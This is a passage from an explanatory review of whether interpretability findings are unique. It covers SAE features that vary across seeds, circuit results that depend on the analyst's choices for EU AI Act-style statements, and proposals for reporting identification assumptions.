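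Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of having a close match in another SAE. Many features reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. The two studies used different models and numbers of features, which may explain the gap between 30% and 75%.

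### When different features give the same predictions

Different features may still predict the same effects of interventions. If they do, the choice between them does not widen the range for a specified edit. Joshi and colleagues use "estimand" for the quantity a study is meant to measure and "equivalence class" for the hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class, even if nobody can say which hypothesis is true.

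The refusal score 0.2h₁ + 0.5h₂ from the earlier sections gives a simple case. Suppose one SAE uses the original axes as its feature directions and another uses rotated ones.

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Effect of one unit of each feature | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.46 and 0.28 |
| Units of each feature in the edit (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1.4 and 0.2 |
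| Predicted effect of the edit, using both features | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Predicted effect, using only the first feature | 0.20 | 0.64 |

When both features are kept, the two SAEs give the same effect for every edit in the plane. But if both teams call their first feature "danger", they will report different effects for danger, 0.2 and 0.46. The last row shows that when each explanation keeps only one feature, the predictions for the edit also differ, and both are wrong.

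For a fixed edit, using several explanations can narrow the range of possible effects. If two explanations give valid ranges of [−0.10, 0.50] and [0.05, 0.60], the effect must lie in their overlap, [0.05, 0.50]. The analyst needs the union, [−0.10, 0.60], only if one range may depend on a false assumption and it isn't clear which.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence for the reply. The features that rarely reappeared in other SAEs came from much the same subspace each time, so the SAEs seem to have learned different axes for a shared subspace. Removing these unstable features also changed the reconstruction and the next-token predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, so a "harmful request" feature is probably more stable than most. But these results are averages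 over general text, and the study did not compare two SAEs' predictions for the same edit.

The reply applies less fully to the small networks. The XOR explanations that passed the interchange test all predict the tested interventions correctly, but their predictions can differ for other interventions. For example, Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on one set of names and found that its accuracy was low on another. An analyst therefore needs a union over explanations only when using an explanation to predict an edit that nobody has run. The two readouts described earlier show how far apart such predictions can be, since they agree on each patch made alone but not on a double patch.

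### From a circuit to a regulatory statement

A company may have to describe its system's reasoning in words rather than predict the result of an edit. For example, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such a description would depend on the analyst.

Mahale combined the options for seven analytic choices involved in finding a circuit in GPT-2 small, again using the Mary and John task. The choices included the search method, the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the random seed, and every option came from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement.

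Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of combinations) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to late layers. The evaluation metric was the most influential choice, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when it was fixed. When Mahale dropped circuit size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed, against 38% for randomly drawn circuits.

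These rates depend on the program that writes the statements. The Act doesn't require statements about which layers matter, and a statement such as "the model picks the name that occurs only once" might vary less. But Mahale also tried statements that tell the people affected by a decision which part of the input matters most. Even with only two such statements possible, 39.5% of pairs disagreed.

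Mahale also tests the reply that the circuits are different descriptions of one mechanism. If they were, they should be right and wrong on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. This is weaker evidence against the reply than it seems. The least accurate circuits were right only about half the time, so they were poor explanations. Among the most accurate, which were right about 95% of the time, pairs agreed on 92% of prompts, and kappa was low mainly because their few errors fell on different prompts. The test also uses ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show whether the circuits predict different results for the same edit.

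Some of this variation may be noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, caution that unstable circuits do not prove non-identifiability. They tried seven settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a task where the model must choose a later year than the one in the prompt. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of prompts, yet their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. Resampling the prompts also changed the circuits, and the overlap between two resampled circuits averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks.

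### Proposals for stating assumptions

Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to follow economics, where authors state the assumptions that let them infer a causal effect from their data. They object to papers that treat a good test score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model, as justification for a causal claim. For example, a steering experiment shows that a feature's direction affects behaviour, but not that the SAE found the model's own features.

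Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part and four not at all. Two people then coded 30 papers for them and also found no dedicated section. But these coders read only abstracts and metadata such as titles and venues, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had one. The ten papers provide fuller evidence, though Lin and Liu selected them deliberately and only one person coded them. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers treated a test score as causal support, depending on how one settles the coders' disagreements.

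Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that identifies the effect;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- for each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

For the invented effect of 0.70, the list would include the assumption of no confounding, and the limit of Γ = 8 would serve as the sensitivity analysis. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for real tests.

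Joshi and colleagues ask for the estimand, the class of interventions and the equivalence class. The equivalence class is the most directly relevant to the choice of features, because it specifies which alternatives the evidence can't rule out and therefore which ranges belong in the union.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer a declared set of causal questions. Under this approach, researchers would state those questions, the kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure error. They would also run the same analysis on comparison networks, such as one with random weights. This check would reveal the problem with Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted maps, which score 100% on random networks. The paper's title refers to a similar problem in a brain-imaging study, which found apparent responses to photographs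 in a dead fish. The paper also distinguishes two reasons that more than one explanation may fit. If the allowed class of explanations is too broad, the remedy is to restrict it. If the network really has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, researchers need more targeted interventions.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard propose repeating a circuit search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and reporting the average overlap, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Mahale proposes declaring all defensible analytic choices and accepting a statement only if a large enough share of them leads to it. No statement in Mahale's study reached 80%. This share is easier to use than a union, which would include all nine statements from Mahale's main analysis, however rare. But the share isn't the probability that a statement is true, because it depends on which options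 the analyst lists and which of them yield a circuit. In Mahale's study, one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the statements.

### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers think this concern with uniqueness is misplaced. In their XOR paper, Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view that if an explanation lets people predict and control a model, it may not matter that other explanations do so equally well. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different basic entities but make the same predictions. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard SAE features as a useful way to break down activations, rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

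Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers built on SAE features that stopped working when the data changed, and edits to a model's knowledge that failed when someone rephrased the question. If the assumptions had been stated, users would have known what to check before relying on the method.

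The pragmatic view is sound for a team that can test an edit on the kind of prompts it will face. If adding a vector reliably produces refusals on those prompts, the team doesn't need to know whether the vector is the model's own "danger" variable. How much non-uniqueness a team can tolerate also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual features. A team steering along a fixed direction can therefore use any axes for that subspace without widening its range, but a team editing one fact can't.
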